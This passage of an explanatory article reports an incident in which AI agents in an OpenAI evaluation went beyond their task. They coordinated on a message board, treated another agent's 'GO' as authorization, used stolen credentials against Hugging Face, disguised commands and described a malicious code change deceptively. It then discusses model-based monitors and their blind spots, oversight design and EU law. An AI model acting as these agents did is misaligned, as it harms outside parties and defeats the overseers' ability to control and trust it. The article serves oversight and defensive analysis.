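| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and saw agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
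| 4–5 July | The software service failed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator access | They rebuilt the service, which also erased the board, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19–20 July | Another alert showed unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them to the intrusion |

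The agents had built a new board by 8 July and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, so the alert that led to a full response came about a week too late. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier signs as missed or not acted on. A better detector alone would not have been enough, because the run continued even after a detector worked on 27 June and responders found the message board.

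The change of goal was also visible in the agents' written reasoning. One noted that its task had originally been a software exercise and that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Another hesitated because Hugging Face's systems were outside its task. A third agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant one wrote "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and continued. It treated a message from another model as a person's consent, as can happen when an orchestrator instructs a subagent. A person reading the exchange would have known that nobody with authority had given permission.

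Reading everything was never realistic, though. At 30 seconds each, 70,000 items take

70,000 × 30 / 3,600 ≈ 583 hours,

or nearly 15 working weeks for one person. And these were only the messages. METR also had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, many of them millions of tokens long. A transcript of two million tokens contains roughly 1.5 million words, which would take 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If all 1,300 were that long, reading them would take one person about 65 years of full-time work.

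### Letting models read the logs

Models can read at this scale, and OpenAI already used them to check agents' written reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. These chain-of-thought monitors covered much of the company's internal coding work and many training runs, but not these tests. OpenAI reports that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the model it uses to review actions in Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

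These results are encouraging, but OpenAI produced them after the fact and had used its investigation to make the monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour. A fairer test would use incidents that OpenAI had not used to tune the monitors. The claim also covers only detection. Suppose a monitor reads 20,000 runs a day and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. If staff spend half an hour on each of those roughly 200 false alarms, that adds up to about 100 hours of work a day.

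METR's investigation shows both the value and the faults of model readers. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and write more than a thousand pages of analysis. They say the investigation would have been completely infeasible in that time without this help.

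But the model made errors that went unnoticed for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a chart and inventing differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The model's first analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another copy of the model review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the agent had approval from the other agents on the message board.

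GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, and made up about 5% of the agents. METR saw no sign that it had lied in its analysis but wasn't confident it could detect a lie. So a monitor can share more than ordinary blind spots with the agents it monitors. If a model accepts another agent's approval as permission when it acts, it may do the same when it reviews. Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge a milder version of this risk, because their operator's reviewing agents came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code.

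Using a monitor from another developer may help, but the evidence on correlated errors suggests that it won't remove the problem. What the monitor has to decide probably matters more. To alert a person, it only has to detect that an agent is contacting a system outside its task. Explaining why the agent did so, or whether it was allowed to, takes much more judgment. I would therefore let a model choose what people read and pause a run, but not close a serious case by itself.

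### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. When the monitors flag something worrying, the system is meant to notify research and security staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders can't confirm within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

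In June the run continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop it. Under the new rule, a run stops unless someone can show that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also setting out who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and building tools to halt whole groups of tests at once. It is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page, since the person paged may be asleep.

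OpenAI is also training the models themselves to stop or ask for clarification when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. It paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it is rewriting its main safety framework. These steps address the failures in the timeline, but the published evidence that they work is still mostly OpenAI's own retrospective testing.

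### Setting up supervision before a run

A builder has five choices to make before leaving models to work alone.

The log should record every message and tool call, with the time, the model that produced it and the person whose authority it relied on. OpenAI's transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct them. The program, not the agent, should write the log and store it where the agent can't reach it. METR found that agents had disguised some of the commands they ran in roughly 7% of transcripts, though only in small experiments that were easy to spot. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read. The shop owner also needs a short list of decisions, because she won't read a full transcript to find out what happened to her discount codes.

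**Which conversations to read.** A random sample shows how common ordinary faults are but usually misses rare ones. If 5 of 1,000 conversations contain a serious fault and a reviewer reads 20 at random, the chance of seeing any of the five is about 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%. The reviewer should therefore also read the conversations most likely to go wrong. In OpenAI's test, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the others, and OpenAI could have identified the unsolved tasks in advance.

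Useful triggers for bringing in a person include an attempt to reach a new system, an instruction from an unknown source, a proposal to change the goal, and a run that continues long after progress has stopped. A missing log or test result should count as a failure. Some of OpenAI's agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join, so it also makes sense to give agents a way to report what they have seen to a person.

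At least one person who is awake should be able to stop the run without asking a manager or relying on the agents to cooperate. If the shop owner works alone, the program should pause the repair when a trigger fires and wait for her. Stopping the run should also revoke the agents' passwords, and a named person who knows why it stopped should decide whether to restart it.

The person responsible for the result should be someone who chose to start the run and had the authority to do so. A reviewing model can find a fault, but it can't refund a customer or decide that a risk was worth taking. If that person hires a company to run the agents, they should agree in advance who checks the work and who pays for mistakes.

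These records also let people investigate afterwards. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish which models took part and under what conditions, which safeguards were active, and how the agents' reasoning changed.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these choices compulsory, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These are either AI used for certain sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness or marking exams, or AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery. The shop's tax repair would not normally belong to either group, and OpenAI's internal test almost certainly didn't.

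Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for unexpected behaviour, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

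*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to take a turn in every conversation. An employer could let one model interview applicants and another assess their answers, as long as a trained person can follow what the models are doing, overturn a rejection and stop the process. It is less clear how much of this the person must actually do. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still difficult to set a standard for when oversight is effective, or for when overseers recognise their own automation bias.

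An overseer who approves 500 rejections a day, spending a few seconds on each, may have every power that the law lists and still not correct any mistakes. An employer could test this by adding some clearly wrong rejections of fictional applicants and counting how many the overseer reverses, much as Anthropic did with dangerous commands.
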